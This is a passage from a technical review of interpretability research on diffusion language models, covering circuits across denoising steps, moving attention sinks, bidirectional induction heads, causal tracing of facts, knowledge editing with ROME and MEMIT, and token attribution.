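Removing the causal mask may enlarge the circuit graph, depending on how the researcher defines its nodes. If each node is a whole attention head, covering every position, the number of edges stays the same. If each position has its own nodes, a head reading ten positions has 100 possible links instead of the 55 that a causal mask allows. The extra links also allow routes that are impossible in an autoregressive model. For example, a word could influence a masked position to its right, and one layer later that masked position could influence another position to its left. A researcher therefore can't exclude a position from a circuit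 merely because it comes after the token being explained.

The denoising loop causes the larger change. A graph of the whole generation needs a copy of the network for every step. For a network with as many edges as GPT-2 Small, 64 steps make about 2.1 million edges, even before dividing the nodes by position. The sampling loop connects the copies by choosing which positions to fill and with which tokens. That choice is discrete, so its gradient is zero wherever it is defined. The same problem limits the Jacobian lens to one step. Edge attribution patching would therefore give a score of zero to any effect that passes through a written token, however large.

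In the Louvre example, the model predicted "in" at the second step, with "Paris" already in place. A circuit for that step takes "Paris" as part of its input. A circuit for the whole generation also has to cover the first step, which produced "Paris". Two researchers could therefore give different but correct accounts of what produced "in", depending on whether they explain that step or the whole generation.

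Autoregressive models also write discrete tokens between forward passes, so a circuit for a whole paragraph would face the same obstacle. Explaining only a single token avoids this obstacle in an autoregressive model but not in a diffusion model.

DiffusionGemma is a partial exception because of the vectors it passes between steps. Engels and colleagues describe each one as an average of the token embeddings (the network's input vectors for tokens), weighted by the predicted probabilities. That average changes smoothly with the scores, so gradients can flow through it.

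Activation patching needs no gradient, so it can trace effects from one denoising step to later ones in any model. A researcher can patch a state at step 3, let the loop run to the end and compare the finished text with that of an unpatched run. Each test requires running all the remaining steps instead of one pass. The difference is also harder to interpret, because the patch may change which positions the model is most confident about and therefore fills first. The two runs then have different positions masked, and a later difference may come from the changed order rather than from the content of the patched state. Forcing both runs to fill the same positions at the same steps would remove this ambiguity.

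Another option is path patching, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes as intervening on only one path through the model. Across steps, this could mean passing on the changed token at one position while restoring the original tokens everywhere else.

### Attention sinks that move

Research on whole generations has so far focused on attention patterns, which are easy to record at every step. The best-studied pattern is the attention sink, a position that receives a lot of attention but carries little meaning. In most autoregressive models, the sink stays at the first token throughout generation.

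Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models*, looked for sinks in LLaDA, Dream and MMaDA-8B, a model for text and images that its developers trained from LLaDA. For each head and step, they computed the average attention that position $j$ receives from all $S$ positions,

$$\bar A_j = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S} A_{ij},$$

and counted $j$ as a sink if this exceeded the average for the other positions by a threshold. They give the threshold as 3, which can't apply to the formula as written because attention weights never exceed 1. The scores are presumably on another scale, such as percentages.

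In LLaDA, an attention sink often stays at one position for several steps and then moves or vanishes, though one lasted only a single step. The sinks tend to fall on whitespace, punctuation and [MASK], and in some of the deepest layers masked and visible positions have separate sinks. Dream's sinks often start at the rightmost masked position and shift left as the text fills in. MMaDA's sinks mostly stay in place, so bidirectional attention does not necessarily make sinks move.

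To test whether the models depend on their sinks, Rulli and colleagues identified the strongest sinks at each step and blocked attention to them at the next. Accuracy on GSM8K changed as follows.

| Model | No sinks blocked | 1 blocked | 5 blocked | 10 blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| LLaDA | 76% | 75% | 73% | 55% |
| MMaDA | 54% | 53% | 54% | 37% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (autoregressive) | 85% | 2% | 2% | 1% |

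The large contrast with Llama recurs on the programming test HumanEval, where blocking one sink lowered Llama's score from 66% to zero but did not lower any diffusion model's score. Rulli and colleagues suggest that blocking a sink makes the model less confident at the affected positions, so the decoding loop fills them in later. Repeating the test with a random decoding order would check this.

There are also two simpler explanations. The procedure blocks the previous step's sinks, so it misses any sink that has just moved. A diffusion model has many other [MASK] and whitespace positions that could become sinks instead. LLaDA's 21-point drop with ten sinks blocked fits the second explanation, in which the model can replace any one sink but its GSM8K performance depends on having some.

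A plausible reason for that need is that a head's attention weights must add up to one, even when no position has anything useful to contribute. Each head adds a weighted sum of value vectors, one per position, to the residual stream, so attention to a position with a small value vector has almost no effect. *One Token Is Enough* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured the lengths of these vectors for 10,000 sink tokens and 10,000 others. In LLaDA, the average length was 2.36 for sinks and 7.60 for other tokens. In Dream, the averages were 3.15 and 7.79.

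They then trained small diffusion models with an extra token that every position could attend to but that could attend only to itself. Across three pairs of models and eight benchmarks, the extra token raised the score in 20 of 24 comparisons. The gains were often large at 0.5 billion parameters and smaller at 1.5 billion. The token worked about as well at the end of the sequence as at the start, which suggests that a sink's function doesn't depend on its position.

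Myrzakhan, Li and colleagues (2026) confirmed the movement in *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* by tracking the average position of the sinks over all heads and layers. The variance of this position across steps was orders of magnitude larger in LLaDA and Dream than in two autoregressive models. They report a drift towards later positions, whereas Rulli and colleagues saw the sinks in individual Dream heads move left. Both can be true, since the average over all heads may move differently from any one head. Myrzakhan and colleagues also used the finding to prune LLaDA, giving less importance to activations at sinks when choosing which weights to delete. With half the weights deleted, the average benchmark score was 0.5 points higher than with one standard method and 0.02 higher than with another, which is weak evidence that the sinks are dispensable.

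Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing the Attention Floating Mechanism in Masked Diffusion Models*, found that the dominant positions receive a smaller share of attention in LLaDA and Dream than in Llama and Qwen. They argue that this flexibility helps diffusion models use retrieved documents. Adding such documents raised LLaDA's average question-answering score by 25.7 points and Llama's by 7.4. But the models also differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the cause of LLaDA's larger gain.

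*SparseD* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports that each head's attention pattern in LLaDA-1.5 and Dream stays highly similar from step to step. This is compatible with sinks that move between steps, because a sink is one column of the attention map and can move while most of the map stays the same. The paper's method for speeding up the models relies on this similarity. After the early steps, it records which links matter for each head, then reuses that selection to the end with little loss of accuracy. Keeping only the strongest 30% of links raised the loss sharply in the early steps but added little in later ones. A circuit from one late step may therefore hold for neighbouring steps, but it is a poor guide to the beginning of the generation.

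These studies cover whole generations, but they describe where heads attend, not what the model computes with the information. Only the blocking and retraining experiments test an effect, and they test the effect of sinks in general without tracing how the model makes any particular prediction.

### Induction in both directions

Induction heads offer a complete mechanism, but only within one forward pass. In an autoregressive model, an induction head copies what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Conmy and colleagues give the example "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", which the model completes with "ley". The circuit needs two layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head stores at "ley" the information that "Durs" came before it. In the later layer, the induction head at the second "Durs" uses that information to attend to "ley" and copy it.

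A masked diffusion model can't use this circuit unchanged. The position to be filled holds [MASK], which has the same embedding everywhere and so carries no information about what to search for. That information has to come from the neighbouring tokens, which can be on either side.

In *Induction in Both Directions*, Catruna and Radoi (2026) trained small autoregressive and masked diffusion models with matching designs. The models had one to three attention layers and no MLPs, and there were three training runs of each kind. They tested the models on 256 random tokens followed by the same 256 tokens. Because the tokens are random, only the repetition can help a model predict them. The induction score measures how much the log-probability of the correct token increases compared with a text that has no repetition.

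One-layer models scored close to zero. The two-layer diffusion models scored 4.13 when the answer was in the first copy and 4.07 when it was in the second, so they copy almost equally well from the past and the future. A score of 4.13 corresponds to a probability about 60 times higher.

The diffusion models' advantage at induction comes from the additional context to the right of the mask. With both sides visible, they scored 4.39, against 3.46 for the autoregressive models. When only the four nearest tokens on the left were visible, the diffusion models scored 2.23.

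To locate the circuit, Catruna and Radoi replaced each head's output with its average on text without repetition. Two heads in the first layer stood out in all six diffusion models they examined. One attends from the mask to the token on its left, and the other to the token on its right. Removing either lowered the score by 1.6 to 3.3. In the second layer, four or five induction heads attend from the mask to the matching position in the other copy and raise the probability of the token there.

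An analysis of the weights supports this account. The first-layer heads record the neighbouring tokens both at the mask and at the possible sources, and the induction heads attend to sources whose record matches the one at the mask. In an autoregressive model the current token is visible, so only the source needs such a record.

In the most direct test, the left and right neighbours of the masked token support different predictions. Suppose the gap is "X [MASK] Y", and the text contains both "X A Q" and "J B Y", so that the left neighbour supports A and the right neighbour supports B. The models gave A and B nearly equal probability. Removing the first-layer head that reads the left neighbour shifted the prediction towards B, and removing the one that reads the right neighbour shifted it towards A.

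The mask rate affects this circuit less than the immediate neighbours do. With the two tokens on each side visible, the score rose slightly, from 4.31 to 4.71, as the share of masked positions approached 90%. When those neighbours were masked, it fell to about 0.5. The models do represent the mask rate, however. Catruna and Radoi found a direction for it in the residual stream and patched that direction from a heavily masked text into a lightly masked one. The prediction became less certain, closing on average about 40% of the gap in certainty between the two texts. Patching between texts with different mask rates can therefore change a prediction even if the words play no part, so a sound comparison uses the same masks in both texts.

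None of these experiments runs the denoising loop, so they can't show when induction occurs during generation. The dependence on neighbours suggests that decoding order would have a large effect. At the first step of an answer, only the position next to the prompt has a visible neighbour, so induction could hardly help anywhere else. It is also uncertain whether large models with MLPs use the same circuit on natural text. Models that corrupt text with random words have no [MASK] to mark the gap and may need a different circuit.

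### Circuits before and after conversion

Dream began as the autoregressive Qwen2.5-7B, so comparing the two models can show what happens to existing circuits when the training objective changes. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) makes this comparison and also compares LLaMA-2-7B with DiffuLLaMA, a diffusion model adapted from it.

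The study uses four tasks. In indirect object identification, the model completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a toy to". In Greater-Than, it gives a year later than one in the prompt. In Countdown, it combines given numbers to reach a target, for example 6 * (8 - 4) for 24. In semantic infilling, it fills in a missing phrase in the middle of a sentence. Text to the right of the answer helps predict it in the last two tasks but not in the first two.

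For each task and pair of models, they took 500 examples that both models solved, scored the edges with EAP-IG and kept the top 1,000 in each model. The corrupted prompts had different words but the same masks. The table shows the number of shared edges, converted from their overlap scores. Average depth is the mean layer of the selected components, weighted by their scores.

| Task | Models | Steps | Shared edges out of 1,000 | Average depth before | Average depth after |
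|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Qwen / Dream | 1 | 324 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| | LLaMA / DiffuLLaMA | 1 | 162 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Greater-Than | Qwen / Dream | 2 | 450 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| | LLaMA / DiffuLLaMA | 2 | 102 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen / Dream | 12 | 16 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| | LLaMA / DiffuLLaMA | 13 | 62 | 17.1 | 5.3 |
| Semantic infilling | Qwen / Dream | 3 | 367 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
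| | LLaMA / DiffuLLaMA | 4 | 35 | 13.1 | 3.9 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion preserves circuits where the text on the left is enough and reorganises them where the model has to coordinate with text on both sides. The evidence is strongest for the tasks at the two extremes, indirect objects and Countdown. For indirect objects, the important components stay in the later layers. Removing the edges the two models share cut accuracy to 28.1%, while removing the same number of other edges left it at 92.4%. For Countdown, almost none of the edges survive, and the important components move about twelve layers earlier in both pairs of models. Dream also solves 47.7% of Countdown problems, compared with 23.6% for Qwen.

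In the middle cases, Dream shares more edges with Qwen on semantic infilling than on indirect objects, so overlap alone doesn't separate the two kinds of task. The depths in the table do separate them, but a further check weakens that result. When Kong and colleagues reran Dream's semantic infilling with two or four steps instead of three, the average depth rose from 3.8 to about 10.6. That reduced the shift from Qwen to about 3 layers, less than the shift of about 4 on Greater-Than. Countdown is the only other task with a large shift, and they didn't repeat the check on it.

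The overlap score also depends on how the prompt is corrupted. In the indirect object task, swapping the two names instead of introducing a different one roughly doubled the score, from 0.193 to 0.390. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that the selected edges aren't circuits in the full sense, because nobody has shown that they reproduce the behaviour without the rest of the network.

On Countdown, setting the most important components in layers 2 to 8 to zero lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 35.2%, while removing random components or ones from later layers left it at 89.4%. Early layers may simply be more fragile, though, as Zhong and colleagues' layer removals in LLaDA suggest. Removing the same number of random components from layers 2 to 8 would be a fairer control, as would repeating the experiment on Qwen.

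The conversion changes the attention mask, the objective and the training data together, so the comparison doesn't show which of them caused the reorganisation. Training Qwen further on Dream's data with Qwen's original objective would show how much of the reorganisation comes from the data alone.

For the indirect-object task, the analysis covers only the step in which Dream writes the name. For the other tasks, Kong and colleagues scored the edges separately at each step and averaged the results. More than 70% of the selected components were the same across steps, and most of the variation was in the edges between them. Averaging over steps is the closest that circuit research has come to analyzing a whole generation, but the averaged graph has no edges between steps. In Countdown, for example, each number the model writes limits what can fill the remaining gaps. The written text carries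 that constraint to the next step, but the averaged graph doesn't include this connection.

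## Causal tracing of facts over positions, layers and steps

A model that completes "The Louvre is located in" with "Paris" must retrieve that fact from its weights. Causal tracing, a form of activation patching, is used to find the positions and layers where the retrieval happens. This is harder in diffusion models, because the search must also cover denoising steps and the state at "Louvre" can depend on the words that follow it. Three studies from 2026 traced facts in masked diffusion models and reached different conclusions, partly because they damaged the input in different ways and restored different amounts of it.

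### Three runs and one score

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed causal tracing on autoregressive models in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It compares three runs on the same prompt. The clean run processes the prompt normally, and the researcher records the internal states. The corrupted run hides the subject, here "The Louvre", which makes the right answer much less likely. Meng and colleagues add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of ordinary embeddings. The restored run uses the same noisy input, but the researcher copies in one state from the clean run and lets the later layers continue from there. If the answer becomes likely again, that state carries information the model needs.

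The indirect effect of a state is the rise in the answer's probability when the researcher restores it. Noise hurts some models more than others, so later studies divide this rise by the total drop:

$$\text{IE} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

Suppose "Paris" has a probability of 0.80 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run and 0.755 in the restored run. The noise removed 0.75 and the restored state brought back 0.705, so the indirect effect is 0.705 / 0.75 = 0.94. An indirect effect of 0 means the state recovers none of the drop, and 1 means it recovers all of it. The indirect effects of different states do not have to add up to 1. The residual stream at layer 10 contains everything that earlier layers wrote at that position, so the states at layers 5 and 10 can both have an indirect effect of 0.9.

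### Where autoregressive models recall facts

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Noise lowered the average probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring states in two places recovered much of that loss. One was the last position of the prompt in the upper layers, which is unsurprising because the model makes its prediction there. The other was the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where restoring the single state at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring the output of any single MLP had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers together. At the last subject token, this recovered up to 6.6 points for MLP outputs but only 1.6 for attention outputs.

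*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) explains how the two sites interact. In "Beats Music is owned by", early MLPs add many attributes of the company to the state at the last token of its name. The relation ("is owned by") then reaches the final position. Finally, attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract "Apple" from the subject's state.

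"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" tested the order in which information reaches the final position by blocking that position's attention to other words. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the remaining words cut it by 35% to 45%, at earlier layers. When the logit lens was applied to the last token of the subject "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". Across subjects, nearly half of the top 50 words in the upper layers also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject.

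The causal mask forces this split between positions whenever the relation follows the subject. The state at "Music" cannot depend on "is owned by", so it can hold only general information about the company, and the model has to select the relevant attribute at a later position.

In "The owner of Beats Music is", the relation comes first, so even with causal attention the subject's state could depend on it. Still, Geva and colleagues found that subject information reaches the final position in the same range of layers whether the relation comes before or after the subject, plausibly because the same weights have to handle both orders. With bidirectional attention, the subject's state could depend on the relation in either order, but a model trained that way might still process the two separately.

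### Three traces of masked diffusion models

The three studies differ in several choices at once.

| Study | How it hides the subject | What it restores | Strongest effect in LLaDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and Jo | Noise | One position at a time, with ten-layer windows for MLPs and attention | Early-to-middle MLPs at the subject's last token |
| Guo and Guo | [MASK] tokens | All subject tokens, over one layer or several | First-layer attention and the next eight MLPs |
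| Yao and colleagues | Noise at every denoising step | All subject tokens, at one layer and one step | Residual stream, layers 8 to 19, at the second and third of eight steps |

In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) stay closest to the original method. They append eight masks to the prompt and measure the answer's probability at the first mask in a single forward pass. They compare LLaDA with LLaMA-3-8B, and Dream with the Qwen model it started from. They find the same two sites in all four models, one in the early-to-middle MLPs at the subject's last token and one in upper-layer attention at the answer position.

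But the early site is weaker in the diffusion models. Traces tend to be sharper for facts a model is sure of, so Park and Jo compared facts with similar clean probabilities. For probabilities between 0.5 and 0.6, peak recovery was 76% in LLaMA against 19% in LLaDA, and 66% in Qwen against 41% in Dream. The gap was smaller for the facts the models were most sure of, but it did not disappear. They conclude that recall in diffusion models is spread over more layers and positions. Two other methods, one based on gradients and one on removing MLP outputs, identified the same early site.

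Guo and Guo replace the subject with [MASK] instead of adding noise. Their clean input masks only the answer, and their corrupted input masks the subject as well. LLaDA saw both kinds of input in training, but it did not see noisy embeddings. Restoring the subject's states in the first nine layers (0 to 8) recovered 0.936 of the drop. Restoring only layer-0 attention recovered 0.238, restoring only the MLPs in layers 1 to 8 recovered 0.781, and restoring both recovered 0.943.

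To find out what layer-0 attention contributes, Guo and Guo let the subject tokens attend to only one group of words at a time. Attention to the relation words preserved 84% of the layer's effect, attention among the subject's own tokens preserved 21%, and attention to the masked answer preserved none. They conclude that the first layer adds the wording of the relation to the subject's state, and that the next eight MLPs use this mixture to look up the fact. In "The Louvre is located in", the state at "Louvre" would then combine the museum with the relation "is located in" almost from the start. An autoregressive model combines the subject and relation much later, at the final position.

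The third study, *TimeROME-DLM* (Yao, Song and colleagues, 2026), is the only one to trace a whole generation. The researchers let LLaDA denoise for eight steps with noise on the subject at every step. In the restored run, they copy in clean states at one layer and one step, then let the model continue to the end. They score each restoration by how much it raises the log-probability of the answer at later steps, giving nearer steps more weight. Restoring the residual stream has a much larger effect than restoring attention or MLP outputs alone. They conclude that the early MLP site found in autoregressive models disappears.

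### How much to restore

The third study offers little support for that conclusion. It covers only eight facts, and it restored all subject tokens together, so it never compared one position with another. It also restored only one layer at a time. Meng and colleagues found that restoring a single MLP output has almost no effect even in GPT-2 XL, where restoring a wider window of layers reveals a clear MLP site. Weak single-layer effects would therefore be expected in LLaDA even if it had such a site.

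The residual-stream result also fits an early lookup. If the MLPs in layers 1 to 8 retrieve a fact, the state at layer 15 already contains it, so restoring that state recovers the fact even if layer 15 did nothing. Guo and Guo observed this directly when restoring the subject's states recovered between 0.7 and 0.9 of the drop up to about layer 24. The effect then moved to the answer position between layers 25 and 28. The band found by Yao and colleagues lies mostly between the lookup and this shift. Their study doesn't explain why the earliest layers scored lower, and eight facts are too few to settle the question.

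Window size similarly affects the MLP results. If ten neighbouring layers each contributed 0.03, none would stand out alone, but a window covering all ten could score about 0.3. With ten-layer windows, Guo and Guo found one peak in layers 0 to 8 and another in layers 18 to 25. When they tested single layers, only layer-0 attention had a large effect (about 0.23), and no MLP exceeded about 0.03. They call the late peak an artefact of adding up many small contributions.

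The single-layer test alone can't justify that conclusion, because the early MLPs are just as weak individually. Two further tests are more convincing. In the first, restoring only MLP outputs recovered 0.917 in the early layers but 0.207 in the late ones. In the second, Guo and Guo restored full states in one group of layers and kept the other group corrupted. Restoring the late states recovered the answer completely, while restoring the early states recovered only 0.019. The late layers are therefore needed to carry the fact to the answer, but they don't perform a second lookup.

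A ten-layer window is also coarser in LLaDA than in GPT-2 XL, because it covers nearly a third of LLaDA's 32 layers but only about a fifth of GPT-2 XL's. With windows this wide, Park and Jo could locate LLaDA's early site only approximately, and they could not have isolated a special role for layer 0.

The diffusion models may show weaker peaks because only one position was restored. In an autoregressive model, only the last token of a name can depend on the whole name, so restoring its state recovers most of what the noise removed. With bidirectional attention, every token of the name can hold the same information, and the answer position can attend to all of them. Park and Jo restored one token and left the others noisy, which could lower the score even if the lookup happened in equally few layers. Restoring the whole subject in all four models would test this, as would repeating the comparison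 on single-token subjects.

### Noise or masks

Each way of hiding the subject has its own problems. Noise leaves traces of the original word and creates embeddings that never occurred in training. Meng and colleagues found that noise only as large as the embeddings' normal variation barely lowered the answer's probability, so there was too little lost probability to restore.

Masking the subject removes it completely but also raises the mask rate. Catruna and Radoi's patching experiment showed that copying the mask-rate signal between texts can change how certain a prediction is. A state copied from Guo and Guo's clean input carries information about the subject, but it may also carry the signal of a lower mask rate, which could account for some of the recovered probability.

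The 84% result for layer-0 attention needs particularly careful interpretation. This layer works directly on the token embeddings, so the relation words, which are the same in the clean and corrupted inputs, have identical value vectors in both runs. What the subject position receives from these words can therefore differ only because it attends to them more or less strongly. If a [MASK] attends to them less than an ordinary noun does, restoring the clean attention output would help even if that output contained nothing specific to the Louvre. Replacing the subject with another of the same kind and length, such as a different museum, would keep the mask rate constant and avoid comparing a noun with a mask.

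A separate experiment by Guo and Guo avoids the problem because it doesn't corrupt the subject. They gave Dream queries about a named entity and used the entity's state after the first layer to choose the matching statement from four about that entity. The choice was correct 54.3% of the time. Accuracy fell to 27.1%, close to the 25% expected by chance, when they removed what the first layer's attention had brought from the relation words. Removing random contributions of the same size had almost no effect. When they inserted the contribution of a different relation, the entity's state matched the statement for that relation in 56.4% of cases, up from 14.9%.

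The wording of the relation therefore does reach the subject in the first layer, at least in Dream. The experiment measures what the state contains and doesn't show that the MLPs use it to recall facts. The finding is also compatible with Park and Jo's, because they located recall at the subject without testing whether the states there depended on the relation. Both kinds of model could recall facts at the same site even if the states there contain different information.

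### What the denoising step adds

In LLaDA, a state restored at the second step can affect the fifth only by changing which tokens the loop writes in between. Yao and colleagues let those tokens vary between runs, so their score combines how much a state helps the model recall the fact with how much the text written at that step influences the rest of the answer. The concentration at early steps could mean that the network retrieves facts then, or that early tokens constrain everything that follows.

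Recording the step at which the loop writes each fact's answer would help distinguish these explanations. If the timing of the effect varied with that step across facts, the decoding order would be the more likely cause.

The single-pass studies avoid this difficulty but can't answer the question about time. Park and Jo trace one-token answers from a fully masked answer slot. Their result concerns the first prediction of a short answer, and the model may recall the later words of a longer answer differently once some of the answer is visible.

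### Editing facts at the traced site

If the MLPs at the subject retrieve a fact, changing their weights should change the fact. Meng and colleagues tested this with Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. It treats one matrix $W$ in an MLP as a memory that returns a value vector for each key vector. The key $k_*$ is the MLP's activation at the subject's last token, averaged over several contexts. The value $v_*$ is a vector that makes the model produce the new answer, which ROME finds by gradient descent. The edit is

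$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*},$$

where $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. The new matrix returns exactly $v_*$ for the key $k_*$. For any other key $k$, the strength of the edit is

$$\alpha(k) = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}.$$

The edit has its full effect at $\alpha = 1$ and none at $\alpha = 0$. A reworded question therefore gets the new answer only if it produces a similar key.

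Park and Jo adapted MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads edits over several layers, for diffusion models. After they edited 500 facts at once, LLaDA produced the new answer for 91% of them and Dream for 97%. Edits worked best at the subject's last token and much less well at tokens after the subject. These results contradict Yao and colleagues' claim that edits at the site used for autoregressive models either fail or ruin the model.

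A successful edit is weak evidence of where recall happens. In LLaDA, the layers with the largest effects in tracing were also the best to edit, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits also worked in later layers that had little effect in tracing.

Yao and colleagues' own edit is a weaker test of their site. It doesn't change the weights, but adds a correction to the residual stream at layer 19 in every denoising step to make LLaDA forget 40 facts about fictional authors. At the strongest setting, the average log-probability of those facts fell from −35.7 to −118.9, but that of the facts the model was supposed to keep also fell, from −34.8 to −89.1. At a gentler setting, the drops were 1.9 and 1.6. The small difference between these two drops suggests that the correction disturbs the model's knowledge of these authors in general. Applying the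 strongest correction only early in denoising reduced the drop on the facts to forget from 83 to 32, so the early steps can't account for the whole effect.

### Answers longer than one token

Park and Jo's edits were much less reliable on longer answers. The table shows how often each model produced the complete new answer.

| Length of new answer | LLaMA | LLaDA | Qwen | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
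| 1 token | 98% | 92% | 100% | 97% |
| 2 tokens | 95% | 60% | 99% | 88% |
| 3 tokens | 92% | 33% | 97% | 47% |
| 4 tokens | 89% | 27% | 95% | 34% |

The procedure fitted each edit with every answer token masked. During generation, the model fills in the answer over several steps, so it makes most predictions with part of the answer already visible, a condition the fitting never covered. An autoregressive model doesn't have this mismatch because both fitting and generation condition each token on the ones before it.

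To check the explanation, Park and Jo selected edits after which LLaDA predicted every token correctly from the fully masked answer, then revealed the correct first token. In 33% to 53% of cases, depending on length, at least one of the remaining predictions became wrong. In full generations, the model often produced only part of the target. For example, after an edit meant to produce "trance", which consists of the tokens "tr" and "ance", LLaDA generated "dance".

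Fitting the edit on partly revealed answers as well as fully masked ones raised success on four-token answers to 73% in LLaDA and 80% in Dream. LLaDA reached only 39% when the longer fitting used only fully masked answers, so extra optimisation alone doesn't explain the gain. The fix worked best when the revealed positions were chosen at random, even though decoding normally fills the most confident positions first.

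### Asking the question in reverse

Reverse questions test a more specific prediction of Guo and Guo's account. Suppose an edit changes the capital of England to Paris. The reverse question asks which country has Paris as its capital, and the edit succeeds if the model gives "England" a higher probability than "France". In an autoregressive model, the edit attaches the new fact to the key for "England", and a question that mentions only Paris doesn't produce that key.

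When Guo and Guo masked the subject and left the object visible, the object's position played the role in the trace that the subject's had played before. Restoring its states in the early layers recovered more than 90% of the drop. An edit should therefore be able to attach the fact to "Paris" as well, using the same sentence with a different word masked. Guo and Guo compared three edits on a benchmark of reverse questions.

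| Edit | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 20.3% |
| Subject as key | 22.5% | 20.1% |
| Subject and object as keys | 42.0% | 73.0% |
| Subject and object as keys, with parts of the relation masked | 63.2% | 83.6% |

The last edit averages its keys over several masked versions (views) of the sentence and fits one value for each direction. Its advantage doesn't come from using more views, since a version with the same number of views as the simpler two-way edit scored 63.8% on LLaDA.

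Published autoregressive editors, including BIRD, which has training objectives for both directions, gain less than three points on reverse questions. These results come from other models and sets of edits, so they indicate the size of the gap only roughly. The second row of the table is more informative because it shows that bidirectional attention alone doesn't make an edit work in reverse. The editor has to write the reverse association explicitly, and the traces of the object position suggest where to write it.

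On reverse questions in LLaDA, an edit with only the subject as a key acted at 8% of full strength, as measured by the edit strength $\alpha$. Adding the object as a key raised $\alpha$ to 56%, and the masked views raised it to 61%. On prompts about other subjects, $\alpha$ stayed near 3%.

Guo and Guo argue that the masked views help because the subject's state contains the relation wording. They say a reworded question therefore produces a different key, and averaging over views covers more of these keys. The measurements give this explanation limited support. On paraphrased questions, the strength was 61% without the views and 62% with them, yet the edit's effect on the answer more than doubled. The views seem to help mainly by producing a better value vector, which works in more contexts once the edit is active.

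Their test of different positions fits the earlier explanation for Park and Jo's weak traces. Writing the edit at the subject's first token worked on 97.5% of the original prompts, compared with 98.2% at its last token, so both tokens evidently carry a usable key. The gap was larger on paraphrases, with success rates of 67.6% at the first token and 82.1% at the last.

Most of these tests only compare the probabilities of two answers. Guo and Guo also had the models write free-form answers to questions they had got completely wrong before editing. With the masked views, 32.5% of LLaDA's answers and 44.6% of Dream's became at least partly correct. Adding Park and Jo's partly revealed answers to the fitting raised LLaDA's figure to 51.1%. On paraphrased versions of the questions, LLaDA's figure was 43.7%.

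## Token attribution when there is no next token

Token attribution scores the words of the input, whereas causal tracing and model editing are used to find where a network stores a fact. In an autoregressive model, the scores usually explain the probability of the next token or of a whole answer. A diffusion model gives the same token a different probability at every denoising step, so a researcher has to choose which probability to explain.

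### Adding up from left to right

An autoregressive model with prompt $X$ gives an answer $y_1,\dots,y_n$ the log-probability

$$\log p(Y \mid X) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid X, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}).$$

An autoregressive model scores an answer by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens from left to right. This order is fixed, so each answer has only one total, which a single forward pass over the prompt and answer can compute. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) say that a word or sentence influences the answer if removing it lowers this total. To test attribution scores, they remove the highest-scoring parts of the input and measure how far the log-probability drops. Each removal requires another forward pass, so many methods estimate its effect from gradients or from attention weights, which are often unreliable on their own. *Probabilistic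 Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) computes its scores entirely from next-token probabilities and assumes that the response follows the prompt in sequence with no gap, which isn't true of a model that can write the end of an answer first.

Even in autoregressive models, these scores can be incomplete because most methods count only the prompt's direct influence on the tokens they explain (Walker and Ewetz, 2025, *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*). Suppose a model reads "dozen", writes "12" as an intermediate result and then uses it in the final answer. If 80% of the answer's attribution goes to "12", and half of the attribution for "12" goes to "dozen", then a direct score for "dozen" omits its indirect contribution of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

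Their method, CAGE, records these shares in a matrix $A$, where $A_{ij}$ is the share of token $i$'s attribution that goes to token $j$. The total influence along all paths is

$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I-A)^{-1}.$$

The sum is finite because influence runs only from earlier tokens to later ones. On several Llama and Qwen models, CAGE improved the faithfulness of the scores by up to 40% on average.

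### One answer, many orders

A masked diffusion model can fill in the same answer in many orders. If it fills one position at a time, an answer of $L$ tokens has $L!$ possible orders, which *See Every Block Once* (2026) notes is too many to add up. There are even more if a step can fill several positions, with 75 instead of 24 for a four-token answer. In the Louvre example, the model used one of these 75 orders, filling "Paris", then "in", then "It" and "is" together.

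Turok, Schiff and colleagues (2026), in *DUEL*, write the probability of producing answer $Y$ by order $\sigma$ as

$$p(Y,\sigma \mid X) = \prod_t \pi(\sigma_t \mid X, Y_{\sigma_{<t}}) \prod_{i\in\sigma_t} p_\theta(y_i \mid X, Y_{\sigma_{<t}}),$$

where $\sigma_t$ is the set of positions filled at step $t$ and $Y_{\sigma_{<t}}$ is the text already visible. The factor $\pi$ is the probability that the decoding rule picks those positions, and $p_\theta$ is the network's prediction. The full probability of $Y$ is the sum over all orders, so it changes with the decoding rule even though the network stays the same.

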